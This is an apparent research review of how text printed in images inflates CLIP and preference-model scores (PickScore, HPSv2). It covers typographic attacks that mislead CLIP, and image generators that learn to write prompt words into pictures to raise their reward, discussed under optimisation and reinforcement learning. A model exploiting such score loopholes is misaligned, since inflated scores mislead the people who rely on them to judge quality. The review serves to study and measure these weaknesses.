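CLIP reads better with only the spelling directions than with its full vector, but it can hardly recognise objects. Part of the loss in recognition comes from the training, which penalised matches between photographs and class names. However, a version trained only to match pictures of words with typed words still recognised just 1.0% of objects. With the visual directions instead, CLIP can barely read but keeps most of its object recognition.

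The separation isn't perfect. Printed strings still lowered object recognition in the visual directions by about ten points, although some of that drop may come from letters covering parts of the object. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten labels, using the visual directions raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, so more than a fifth were still misclassified. The two matrices were also trained separately, so their 64 and 256 dimensions don't divide the whole space between them.

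These results are compatible with the multimodal neurons if a printed word changes the image's vector in two ways. The word CAT on a picture would move the vector along the spelling directions, towards any text that contains "cat", and also towards pictures of cats. Both could raise the similarity with the prompt "a cat". When the prompt contains the exact printed word, the first change probably has the larger effect, because finding a word's typed form became nearly impossible without the spelling directions.

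### The attention heads that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated how information about lettering gets into the image vector in five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. These models are vision transformers, which keep a vector for each patch of the image and an additional one, the class token, from which they compute the final image vector. In every layer, several attention heads bring information from the patches into the class token. Each head assigns a weight to every patch, and patches with larger weights contribute more.

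The researchers took pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and printed the name of a wrong class on each. They trained two simple classifiers on the class token from each layer, one to predict the object and the other the printed name. The object classifier improved gradually across the layers. The name classifier did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models. The name classifier only had to distinguish the names of known classes, so this figure doesn't measure how well the models read arbitrary text.

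To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little or none. They then calculated how much of each head's attention fell on the lettering:

T(head) = Σₓ (weight on patches with text in image x) / (weight on all patches in image x)

In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The name classifier began to improve sharply only after the layers that contain these heads. The highest-scoring head also reacted to lettering in ordinary ImageNet pictures, where the researchers found that strong responses came from incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags.

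A head could place its weight on lettering without affecting the model's answer, so the researchers also changed the heads directly. A head can also give weight to the class token, which brings in nothing from the patches. They fixed this weight at a value α between 0 and 1 and rescaled the weights on the patches to sum to 1 − α. As α increased in the selected heads, the model gave less probability to the printed name and more to the object. This is direct evidence that these heads carry the text that misleads the model.

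A few attention heads account for much of the effect. Hufe and colleagues removed heads one at a time, keeping a removal only if it helped on pictures with a wrong name printed on them, and stopped before accuracy on plain pictures fell by a full percentage point. They removed 8 heads from ViT-B and 24 from ViT-H. Before the removal, ViT-H recognised 83.7% of the plain pictures but only 54.1% of those with a wrong name. Afterwards, it recognised 83.4% and 75.3%, so the method is also a possible remedy.

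In the IIIT5K test, the model picks the word shown in a cropped photograph from a list. With the shorter lists, switching off the selected heads lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0%, but ViT-H's only from 63.5% to 51.3%, so the larger model evidently has other ways to bring text into the class token. Switching off the heads also leaves the text in the patch vectors. This matters for language models that receive those vectors, but not for CLIPScore, which uses only the final image vector.

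### An encoder trained on pictures of captions

Ordinary CLIP learns to read as a by-product of matching images to captions. In *CLIPPO*, Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby (2022) made reading necessary by removing the text encoder. They printed every caption on a blank image in a plain bitmap font and trained one image encoder on both photographs and pictures of captions, using the same contrastive task.

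CLIPPO recognised 61.4% of ImageNet photographs from class names printed in images. A standard model with two encoders, trained on the same data, recognised 65.1% from typed names, and a model that used one shared network for images and typed text recognised 62.3%. CLIPPO had less than half as many parameters as the standard model. An image encoder with no built-in knowledge of letters or words can therefore learn from contrastive training to process text nearly as well as a text encoder, at least when the lettering is clean.

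Tschannen and colleagues also tested how much of a sentence a standard CLIP image encoder can use. They printed sentences from film reviews as images and trained a classifier on the unchanged encoder's output to tell whether each was positive or negative. The classifier was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 78.3% for CLIPPO and about 50% for guessing. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the standard image encoder scored zero, which is chance level, even after further training on the task. This is consistent with the encoder registering individual words better than their order. However, captions from the web are rarely full sentences, and the standard text encoder did little better.

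CLIPPO was no more vulnerable to typographic attacks than the two comparison models, although half of its training inputs were pictures of text. A model that reads better doesn't necessarily give printed words more weight than objects. One possible explanation is that CLIPPO's vectors for photographs and for pictures of captions form two separate clusters, so a photograph with a label on it may still fall among the photographs. All three models also learned from the same web images, and therefore from the same parrot captions (captions that repeat text visible in the image).

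### Letters, letter groups or whole words

None of these experiments settles which visual units CLIP recognises. The results with nonsense strings rule out a pure memory for whole word shapes. They don't show that the encoder identifies every letter, because random strings are easy to tell apart. Among 20,000 strings of three to eight letters, with all lengths equally likely, the expected number of others that share both a given string's length and its first three letters is

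19,999 / (26³ × 6) ≈ 0.19

About 83% of the strings would then have no such double. A model that registered only three letters and the string's approximate width could do better than CLIP's 61.8%.

Some of the units that Goh and colleagues describe suggest that CLIP recognises groups of letters. Besides the "-ing" detector, they list a unit that responds to "Philadelphia", "Philippines" and "Philip", which share little except their first letters, though they say such combinations may be coincidences. If CLIP does recognise words by letter groups, a misspelt word would get much of the correct word's score, which matters for judging garbled text.

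It is also unclear how well the measurements apply to ViT-H/14, the model that PickScore and HPSv2 start from. Goh and colleagues mostly studied a convolutional network, and the blank-background scores and the separate directions come from ViT-B/32, which divides the image into far fewer, larger patches. The average cosines of 0.317 and 0.368 can't be assumed to hold for ViT-H/14, because the usual range of cosines differs between models.

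The weakness carries over to ViT-H. Hufe and colleagues found that a wrong printed name lowered ViT-H's accuracy by 29.7 points and ViT-B's by 27.4 points. ViT-H was also better at reading cropped words. But size alone doesn't predict how strongly words mislead a model. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, Westerhoff and colleagues measured accuracy on the sticky-note photographs at 74.7% for ViT-B/32, 61.9% for the much larger ViT-g/14, and 70.9% for the still larger ViT-bigG/14.

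## Does CLIP score an image higher when it shows words from the prompt?

On average it does, at least when the prompt is a caption from the web. The most direct evidence comes from *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. Lin and colleagues painted over the words that images from LAION-2B shared with their captions, and the average cosine similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.299. When they painted over random areas of similar shape, it only fell to 0.334. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a CLIP model that was not trained on human preferences.

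### Painting out the words

DeepSolo, the program that found the text in LAION-2B, also outlines each piece of lettering. A second program filled the outlined areas using the surrounding pixels. Lin and colleagues made one version of each image without the words it shared with its caption and another without any text. Filling an area can damage a picture even where there is no lettering, so they also made control versions using outlines taken from other images. The captions stayed the same throughout.

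| Version of the image | Mean cosine with the caption |
|---|---|
| With its text, unaltered | 0.3358 |
| Without the words shared with the caption | 0.2993 |
| Control for the shared words | 0.3341 |
| Without any of its text | 0.2974 |
| Control for all text | 0.3260 |
| Other images, which had no text to begin with | 0.3223 |

Painting over random patches instead of the shared words lowered the score by only 0.0017, so damage from the painting explains less than 5% of the 0.0365 drop seen when the shared words were covered. The difference, 0.0348, is the best estimate of how much the matching words add to the score. It may be slightly too low, because a random patch sometimes covers an object or part of the image's own lettering.

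Images whose text had all been painted over also scored well below images that never had any text, and damage from the painting explains only part of that gap. A book cover without its title, for example, probably has little left that matches the caption.

The effect varies widely between images. Pairs whose score fell by 0.3 or more without the shared words had got most of that score from the text. Text size predicted the effect poorly. Large text didn't usually produce a higher score, and *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* reports that removing small text could also change the score considerably.

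Some images scored higher without their text. This tends to happen when the text has little to do with what the picture shows, as in the paper's examples of a bag with the name EMILY on it and a picture with a watermark. Text that the caption doesn't mention can move the image's vector away from the caption's.

The same test on CC12M suggests that such distraction is common. The mean score rose slightly, from 0.2892 with only the shared words removed to 0.2912 with all text removed, even though removing all text meant painting over more of each image. For a prompt such as "a cat", the word CAT would therefore probably raise the score, while an unrelated word would be more likely to lower it.

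### What the gap would mean for a preference model

PickScore's formula multiplies the cosine by CLIP's temperature. The documentation of one evaluation tool, eval-learn's *CLIP Score*, gives this as about 100 for OpenAI's standard models, so the gap of 0.0348 becomes 3.48 units. For two images that are otherwise equal, the preference formula gives

odds = exp(100 × 0.0348) = exp(3.48) ≈ 32

The image with the matching words would have a probability of about 97% of winning. It would still be more likely to win against a better picture, as long as that picture's cosine advantage was below 0.0348.

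The odds of 32 to 1 are an illustration and were not measured on any reward model. The gap is an average over web images scored by ViT-B/32, whereas PickScore and HPSv2 start from the larger ViT-H/14. Preference training might also shrink or enlarge the effect. The gap varies so much between images that the odds for a particular pair could be very different.

The scores of real image generators also help show how large the gap is. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) tested four generators on 1,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Three people rated each generated image and each original photograph from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its caption.

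| Source of the images | CLIPScore | Mean human rating of the match |
|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 0.82 | 3.73 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.78 | 4.35 |
| Real photographs | 0.76 | 4.78 |
| CogView2 | 0.68 | 3.55 |
| GLIDE | 0.68 | 2.96 |

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, so a gap of 0.0348 becomes 0.087. That is slightly more than the difference in CLIPScore between the real photographs and GLIDE's images, which people rated almost two points apart. The comparison is rough because the usual range of cosines depends on the CLIP model and the images.

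The table also shows how little CLIPScore separates good images. Stable Diffusion's pictures scored 0.02 above the real photographs, although people judged that the photographs matched the captions better. Otani and colleagues concluded that CLIPScore was already saturated and might no longer be useful for evaluating the best generators of the time. The scores of several good candidates for a prompt probably differ by less than a matching word could add, so the word could decide which ranks first.

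### Web captions and prompts

LAION captions are a poor substitute for prompts in one respect. The caption of a book cover is often just the title and author, so painting out the printed words removes most of what the caption describes, and the score should fall. A good picture of a cat already matches the prompt "a cat", so adding the word CAT might raise its score less than a title raises the score of a book cover.

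Showing a word from the prompt could also raise the score by more, because prompts can be very short. The word "CAT" in an image repeats the only informative word in the prompt "a cat", while many parrot captions share only a few of their words with the text in the image. The removal test can't show whether the effect is larger, because it doesn't compare a picture of a thing with the same picture plus the thing's name.

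The choice of images may also exaggerate the drop. LAION's filter used the same ViT-B/32 model as the removal test, so the test probably contains too many images in which the words helped. The random patches can't correct for this, because they come from the same selection of images. The bias towards text is strongest among the highest scores. Lin and colleagues found that images full of words from their captions dominated the 5% of LAION-2B pairs with the highest scores.

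CC12M provides a partial check, since its makers didn't select pairs with CLIP. Across the whole collection, removing the shared words lowered the mean from 0.3021 to 0.2892, a drop of only 0.0129. However, only 37% of the images contained any text. If the others kept their scores, the average drop for an image with text was

0.0129 / 0.37 ≈ 0.035

The drop in LAION-2B was 0.0365 before subtracting the damage from painting, nearly the same as the drop in CC12M. Lin and colleagues didn't report results for random patches in CC12M, and some of its drop must come from the painting. Still, the filter doesn't seem to be the main reason for the effect. CC12M's captions also come from the web, so this check doesn't address the difference between captions and prompts.

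### Adding words to photographs

Tests that add a word to a photograph are closer to the case of the labelled cat. In the sticky-note test by Westerhoff and colleagues, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave the object's name a higher cosine similarity than the word on the note in 99.1% of the clean copies, but in only 26.6% of the copies with the word in a printed font. So a photograph of a clock with "taxi" printed on a note would usually match "taxi" better than "clock".

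Nothing else in the picture changed, so the printed word must have raised the score for its own text relative to the score for the object's name. The accuracy figures don't show how much each cosine changed. The cosine with "taxi" may have risen, the cosine with "clock" may have fallen, or both. The clock picture would score better for the prompt "taxi" only if its cosine with "taxi" rose.

*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) examined which words mislead CLIP most easily, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the cosine similarity between the target image and the attack text was high. This could happen even if every word added the same amount to the score, because a word that already scores close to the correct label needs only a small increase to overtake it. The result therefore doesn't show that a fitting word, such as CAT on a picture of a cat, raises the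 score the most.

*Scendi Score* (2024), which proposes a measure of how varied a generator's images are, examined the CLIP vectors of images from ten ImageNet classes, each printed with one of ten class names chosen at random. The vectors differed mainly by the printed name rather than by the object pictured. Removing the direction for a prompt such as "text reading 'cassette player' on top of image" made it possible to group the images by what they pictured.

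These results make it very likely that printing CAT on a picture of a cat would raise its score for "a cat", but they don't show by how much. A direct test would be to print words from the prompt on generated images and record the change in CLIPScore. Researchers have already tried such overlays on VLM judges, which are language models that grade images.

### Scientific figures with scrambled labels

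The clearest evidence from generated images comes from scientific diagrams, where the generator also supplies the words. In *AutomaTikZ*, Belouadi, Lauscher and Eger (2023) gave language models the captions of human-made figures and had them write new figures in TikZ, a programming language for drawings. GPT-4 and Claude 2 tended to copy the caption into the drawing. Their figures had CLIPScores (cosine times 100) up to 2.1 points higher than figures by the researchers' own fine-tuned models, but were up to 6.6 points less similar to the human-made figures when CLIP compared image with image.

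Copying could explain the higher scores, but so could better drawing. To separate the two, Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025), in *TikZero*, scrambled the text in every figure with ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so that "loss" becomes "ybff". The boxes, arrows, layout and number of letters stay the same, but the words no longer match the caption. They then recomputed CLIPScore with SigLIP, a CLIP-style model from Google. SigLIP is less easily misled by text than many CLIP models, but in the tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, a SigLIP ViT-B/16 model still matched about a quarter of the photographs to the printed word rather than the object.

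| Figures made by | CLIPScore × 100 | After the cipher | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 24.9 | 12.2 | 48.9% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| TikZero | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |
| People | Not given | Not given | 50.8% |

AutomaTikZ v2 reads the caption as text and can easily copy from it, whereas TikZero first turns the caption into image features, so the part that writes the code never receives the words. AutomaTikZ v2 led TikZero by 5.7 points with normal text but by only 0.8 after the cipher. Another version of TikZero, trained with a different loss, scored 10.6 points before the cipher and 8.2 after it, which put it slightly ahead of AutomaTikZ v2. Belouadi and colleagues concluded that AutomaTikZ v2 had led mainly because of string matching, not better visuals.

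GPT-4o's score fell the most but was still the highest after the cipher. Its lead over TikZero+, a version of TikZero that also reads the caption as text, shrank from 7.6 points to 1.8. Copied words therefore seem to account for much of GPT-4o's lead, but probably not all.

The cipher removes matching words, but it also adds nonsense. Strings such as "ybff" are rare in captions and diagrams, and they may move the image's vector away from the caption more than blank labels would. The drop in score therefore combines the loss of matching words with any penalty for the nonsense. Replacing the labels with real but unrelated words, or leaving the boxes empty, would help separate these effects. Painting words out, as in the LAION test, adds no new strings but can leave traces in the picture. Both methods lowered the scores substantially, so neither the nonsense nor the paint is likely to be the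 whole explanation.

The share of its score that a model keeps without labels can also be misleading. The original AutomaTikZ model kept 75.0%, more than TikZero, but started with only 4.0 points. Belouadi and colleagues suggest that this low starting score may explain the high share. A high share can mean that the drawing matches the caption well without its labels, or that neither the drawing nor the labels matched it much.

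### When the higher score is deserved

Figures made by people also lost about half of their score. Their makers added words to label the parts of a diagram, not to raise a CLIPScore. A diagram of an encoder and a decoder needs to label them, and its caption uses the same terms because it describes the same parts. A measure of how well a figure fits its caption should give some credit for these labels, just as it should for the title on a book cover. Lin and colleagues note that slogans and brand logos also convey their meaning partly through text.

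By this standard, TikZero's 71.9% isn't necessarily better than AutomaTikZ v2's 50.8%, because TikZero's figures may lack labels they should have. AutomaTikZ v2 kept the same share as the human-made figures, so its loss under the cipher is weak evidence that it copied too much. GPT-4o kept about nine percentage points less than the human-made figures, and Belouadi and colleagues suspect that it copies captions too much, which inflates its score.

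Human annotators may also have given AutomaTikZ v2 some credit for showing words from the caption, even though its drawings were less like the originals than TikZero's. Annotators chose the best and worst match for each caption among figures from four of the systems, which gave each system a score between −1 and 1. GPT-4o scored 0.40, TikZero+ 0.03, AutomaTikZ v2 −0.18 and TikZero −0.25, the same order as CLIPScore gave with the text intact. When annotators judged similarity to the human-made figure instead, TikZero (−0.02) was clearly ahead of AutomaTikZ v2 (−0.26).

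The experts in the 2023 study showed a similar tendency. In 75% of the cases where they chose GPT-4's figure as the best match, that figure repeated more of the caption than the one they ranked worst. Belouadi and colleagues called this a slight bias towards images of text. It could equally be a reasonable preference for labelled diagrams, since the count doesn't distinguish useful labels from a pasted caption.

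The length of the copied text helps distinguish labels from pasted captions. In the 2023 study, figures made by humans or by the fine-tuned models hardly ever repeated more than five consecutive words of the caption. Claude 2 and especially GPT-4 copied longer passages, sometimes perhaps the whole caption. A copied sentence can stand in for something the model failed to draw, whereas a label names a part of the drawing. CLIPScore doesn't reliably distinguish the two, and a pasted caption may raise the score at least as much as a set of correct labels.

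The right amount of credit for visible text depends on the kind of picture. Good diagrams lost half their score under the cipher because they contain words that belong there. A good photograph for the prompt "a cat" usually contains no lettering, so the cipher would not change its score. If a generator's cat pictures lost a large part of their scores under the cipher, that would suggest the generator was copying words from the prompt into them.

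## Does training on human preferences remove the effect?

PickScore and HPSv2 probably still give higher scores to images that show words from the prompt. As of December 2026, though, no published experiment appears to have measured how printing words from the prompt on an image changes its PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward score. The tests with painted-out words, sticky notes and scrambled diagram labels all used CLIP-style models without preference fine-tuning. The evidence for the reward models is indirect, and comes from how preference training works and how it affected CLIP's other tendencies.

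### How a choice changes the weight of a word

Suppose a model adds w points to an image's score if the image shows a word from the prompt. In a pair where only image A shows the word, the model predicts that A wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w + d)))

where d is A's lead in everything else. The derivative of the training loss with respect to w is

∂L/∂w = p − y

where y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose the other image and ½ for a tie. Training lowers w when this derivative is positive on average, which happens when the model predicts more wins for images with the word than people give them.

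With the invented cosines from earlier, the predicted probability that people prefer the labelled cat to the plain cat is 88%. If people chose the labelled cat half the time, the average derivative would be 0.38 and w would fall. Training can therefore weaken the effect even if people don't dislike matching words, as long as the words influence their choices less than they influence CLIP's scores. If people chose the labelled cat 95% of the time, perhaps because they like posters, w would rise.

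If both images show the word, or neither does, the weight for matching words, w, cancels out of the score difference. The derivative with respect to w is then zero, so the pair gives no direct information about w. A real network has no separate weight for matching words, so training on other features could still shift its response to lettering, but not in a predictable direction.

The training data may contain only a small number of informative pairs, in which one image shows a word from the prompt and the other doesn't. PickScore was trained for 4,000 steps with 128 pairs each, or 512,000 pairs in total. If one pair in 1,000 were informative, training would include about 500 of them. LAION-2B, by comparison, has 663.6 million images whose visible text shares a word with their caption.

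Training can also change how a model scores all lettering, whatever it says. Su and colleagues split a reward into an image's average score over all prompts and a remainder that depends on the prompt. A penalty for all lettering would belong to the average, and a bonus for words that match the prompt would belong to the remainder. Both images in a preference pair have the same prompt, so a change in either part can explain a choice. If people often rejected images with garbled writing, the model might learn to penalise all lettering. The labelled cat would then lose points, but the word CAT would still score better than the word BUS.

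### Text in the preference data

The papers that introduced the three main data sets describe the generators, the prompts and the instructions, but they don't report how many images contain text or how many prompts ask for it.

| Data set and model | Source of the images | Prompts | Basis for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, for PickScore | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, versions of Stable Diffusion XL | Written by the people who chose | Personal preference |
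| HPD v2, for HPSv2 | CogView2, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, COCO photographs | COCO captions and user prompts rewritten by ChatGPT | Aesthetic appeal, image quality, match with the prompt |
| ImageRewardDB, for ImageReward | Stable Diffusion | User prompts | Match with the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness |

At least one of these generators could hardly write. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 50 images for each of ten prompts in a text category. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and a majority approved only 0.4% of the 500 images. For ten prompts about colours, the figure was 91.2%. If two images for a text prompt succeed independently at that rate, exactly one of them is good in

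2 × 0.004 × 0.996 ≈ 0.8%

of pairs. Pairs from this generator would therefore rarely show the model a correct rendering beside a failed one. The Stable Diffusion XL versions in Pick-a-Pic may have done better.

Requests for text also seem to have been uncommon. Kirstain and colleagues list ten example prompts from Pick-a-Pic, and none of them asks for words, although "Alexander the great, cover art, colorful" would suit a title. If users preferred covers with the right title, their choices would have strengthened the effect. Xu and colleagues sorted ImageReward's 8,878 prompts into twelve categories, none of them for lettering. Users now ask for more text. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses difficult prompts drawn from requests that people made on a public comparison site between January and March 2026, and text rendering is one of the six categories of requirements it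 checks.

The instructions gave annotators little guidance on lettering. Wu and colleagues told annotators to rank a more attractive and faithful image above a badly distorted one, even if the distorted image matched the prompt better, and to decide by prompt match only when the images were otherwise similar. Their instructions don't mention text in images. Xu and colleagues provided checkboxes for repeated objects, malformed bodies, blur and harmful content, but none for garbled or unrequested text. Annotators could still have treated bad lettering as a fidelity problem and ranked an image lower for it.

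Both groups of annotators also worked with machine-translated prompts, which were in Chinese for ImageReward. Someone who reads a prompt in Chinese may be less likely to notice or care that the image contains an English word from the original prompt. Their choices would then depend little on matching words. By the formula above, this should weaken the effect if enough pairs contained such words.

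### How far preference training changes CLIP

Su and colleagues gave PickScore and HPSv2 the same tests as CLIP. In these tests, a model chooses between a correct and an incorrect caption for an image, so guessing would give 50%.

| Test | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 68.2% | 63.8% | 66.3% |
| Wrong caption adds something | 89.9% | 81.6% | 91.9% |
| Wrong caption replaces an object or attribute | 85.4% | 80.6% | 81.9% |
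| Wrong caption swaps attributes between objects | 71.9% | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| Counting up to ten | 82.6% | 73.8% | 79.9% |

Preference training didn't make the models better at interpreting scenes, and on most tests it made them slightly worse. None of the tests measured the effect of visible text. If a model still can't check a scene reliably, a printed word that names the right thing may still be a useful clue. But PickScore also lost some of CLIP's ability to match captions with objects, and it might have lost some of the ability to match captions with printed words too.

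Nothing in PickScore's training protects CLIP's ability to read text in images. Kirstain and colleagues tried a version of the loss that also used the other images in the batch as wrong answers, as CLIP's original training does, and expected it to preserve CLIP's general abilities. Accuracy on their test set was 65.2% with this version, compared with 70.5% without the extra images, so they did not use it.

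PickScore still tends to select images that CLIP scores as a good match for the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and used different models to select the best one. PickScore's selection had a higher score under the original CLIP model than an aesthetics predictor's selection, which ignores the prompt, in 90.5% of cases. It also scored higher on the aesthetics predictor than CLIP's own selection for 68.5% of prompts. Training on human preferences seems to have added a preference for attractive images to CLIP's matching without replacing it.

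HPSv2 could also have acquired most of its ability to predict preferences without large changes to the network. Wu and colleagues varied how many layers they trained. The original CLIP model predicted 65.1% of the choices in their test set. Training only the last 5 of the image encoder's 32 layers, along with part of the text encoder, raised this to 82.3%, and training the last 20 raised it to 83.3%. With the text encoder frozen, accuracy was 82.9%. Hufe and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry lettering into the image vector are in the second half of the network, so HPSv2's training could have changed them. But the small gain from training the extra layers suggests that predicting people's choices didn't require much change to those layers, although the last few layers could have learned to discount the text.

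Another CLIP bias is much weaker in models trained on human preferences. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that CLIP undervalues images with more detail than the prompt mentions, because the extra content moves the image's vector away from the prompt's. They compared images that Pick-a-Pic users had preferred with richer images made from more detailed versions of the same prompts. CLIP scored the richer image higher in 52.8% of pairs, HPSv2 in 71.6% and PickScore in 75.4%. They treat the remaining cases as a flaw inherited from CLIP, but their test assumed that the richer image was better, and people might have preferred the simpler one in some pairs.

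Preference training can also add a bias that CLIP lacked. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and scored the results against "a photo of a face". The strength of the edit towards an attractive face correlated at 0.64 with PickScore and 0.68 with HPSv2.1, the strongest correlation of any attribute for both models. For CLIP, attractiveness wasn't among the top five. The correlation for ImageReward was only 0.30, perhaps because its annotators' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. A separate study by Mannering and colleagues supports this explanation. Its 47 participants tended to rank faces they found attractive higher even when asked about image quality, but the tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

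These results show that about an hour of preference training can substantially change a model's response to a visible feature. But most pairs of generated images probably differ in detail, and portraits are common in the data, so the models had many chances to learn from both. Pairs in which only one image shows a word from the prompt are probably much rarer, so the word effect is more likely to have survived, perhaps in a weaker form. Ban, Hsu and colleagues observed that some reward models can encourage unrequested garbled text, but they don't say which models, and garbled text may score higher for reasons other than matching the prompt.

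### A test that would answer the question

A direct test would score five versions of the same picture, for example a cat:

- with no text
- with the word CAT on a small patch
- with an unrelated word such as BUS on the patch
- with the scrambled word TCA (not ACT, which is also a word)
- with the patch left blank.

The patch, font and position would stay the same. The blank patch would control for the label covering part of the picture, and the scrambled word would have a similar role to the cipher that Belouadi and colleagues applied to diagrams. Using each word on pictures of both cats and buses would cancel out any effect of its particular letters. Researchers would score every version against both "a cat", which doesn't ask for text, and "a cat with the word CAT on a label", which does.

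Two differences in score matter most:

matching effect = score with CAT − score with BUS

lettering effect = score with BUS − score with the blank patch

Researchers would calculate both differences for PickScore, HPSv2 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, the model that PickScore and HPSv2 start from. They would compare ImageReward with BLIP, its own starting model. Preference training may stretch or compress all of a model's scores, so researchers should divide each difference by the typical gap between the scores of two ordinary images for the same prompt.

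| What preference training did | Matching effect for "a cat", compared with the base model | Lettering effect, compared with the base model | Matching effect when the prompt asks for CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the habit alone | Same | Same | Same |
| Weakened it | Smaller | Same | Smaller |
| Strengthened it | Larger | Same | Larger |
| Taught the model to reward only requested text | Near zero | Same | Still large |
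| Taught a dislike of all lettering | Same | Lower | Same |
| Taught a liking for all lettering | Same | Higher | Same |

More than one of these changes could occur together. If the matching effect were positive and the scrambled word TCA scored nearly as well as CAT, the model would be responding to the letters more than to the correctly spelled word.

The matching effect alone can't show that a model is wrong, because people might like the label too. People should judge the same pairs, with the prompt shown and ties allowed. If they chose the labelled cat over the plain one 20% of the time for "a cat" and PickScore predicted 70%, the model's error would be 50 percentage points. With one independent choice on each of 400 pairs, the margin of error for the human figure would be about four points. Adding the badly drawn labelled cat would show whether the word can also outweigh a bad drawing.

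## What happens when image generators are trained or steered by these scores?

In 2021, programs that adjusted a picture to raise its CLIP score were already writing words from the prompt into it. If the word CAT slightly raises a cat picture's score, someone comparing two scores may never notice the bias. A program that searches for higher scores keeps the changes that help, however small, so lettering can build up until the bias is obvious. The amount of lettering depends on the method.

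### How a small bonus grows

Best-of-n selection is the mildest method, because it only chooses among finished images. Suppose one in 100 of a generator's pictures for "a cat" shows the word CAT, and such a picture always gets the highest score. Picking the best of four would then return one with the word about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴), and picking the best of 100 would do so about 63% of the time. Both figures would be lower if pictures with the word didn't always score highest. If the generator never writes CAT, selection can't produce the word. No published study seems to have counted how often text appears in images chosen this way.

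Following the score's gradient can create lettering where there was none, through many slight changes to pixels, brush strokes or the generator's internal numbers. The process can start from a half-formed letter if that letter already raises the score slightly. CLIP's partial response to similar spellings suggests that half-formed letters may do this.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. For a prompt c, call the noisy image at step t xₜ, the finished image x₀ and its reward r(x₀, c). Training moves the generator in the direction

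average of r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

which makes every step on the way to a high-scoring image more probable. Black and colleagues first subtracted the average reward for the prompt and divided by the standard deviation. This division can enlarge a small bonus. If the scores for a prompt typically vary by 0.2 points, a word that adds 0.2 points moves an image up by a full standard deviation.

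The usual penalty for drifting away from the original generator is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of images is from the old one. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty gives each image x a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

where p₀ is the original generator's probability. If a word adds w to the reward, and images with and without it otherwise score alike, then

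new odds of the word = old odds × exp(w / β)

A generator that writes CAT in 1% of its pictures before training would write it in 2.7% afterwards if the penalty β equalled w, and in 60% if β were a fifth of w. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the formula shows how much more common a rare feature can become when the penalty is weak.

Training can still reward text only if the generator sometimes produces something letter-like. Large training runs make that likely. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, each update used 24 images for each of 48 prompts. If 1% of those images showed a useful word, each update would include about 12 examples. Behavior learned on one prompt can also spread to others. Black and colleagues' original generator never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", and they attribute its later improvement to learning from other prompts.

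### Lettering in CLIP-guided pictures

An image's CLIP score can rise without added letters or any visible change. *FuseDream* (2021) reports that small pixel changes along the score's gradient gave an almost identical picture with a much higher score. In its example, optimising a picture of a dog towards a cat raised the score, but the picture still showed a dog.

*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) made this shortcut harder to use. It drew with curved strokes instead of pixels, typically 256 of them, and at each step scored several randomly cropped and tilted copies of the drawing. Drawings made without the altered copies scored well but looked like nonsense, while those made with them were recognisable, and some contained words. The drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" has letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner, "Third Eye" has rough versions of both words scattered across it, and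 a drawing for "Hashtag" repeats the word many times.

Lettering probably survives this treatment because it stays legible when the image is cropped or tilted, whereas a pattern of tiny pixel changes doesn't survive. Protecting the score against invisible noise may therefore leave lettering as one of the easier ways to raise the score. When Frans and colleagues also penalised similarity to the phrase "Words and text", the hashtag drawing had fewer words and more faces. But they chose their examples by hand, give no rates, and found that many such negative prompts had hardly any effect.

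VQGAN+CLIP adjusts the internal code of the image generator VQGAN until CLIP gives the picture a high score. Its pictures contained the written words "peas", "time", "focus" and "police" in work by Materzyńska and colleagues, and "peas", "corn" and "flower" in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023).

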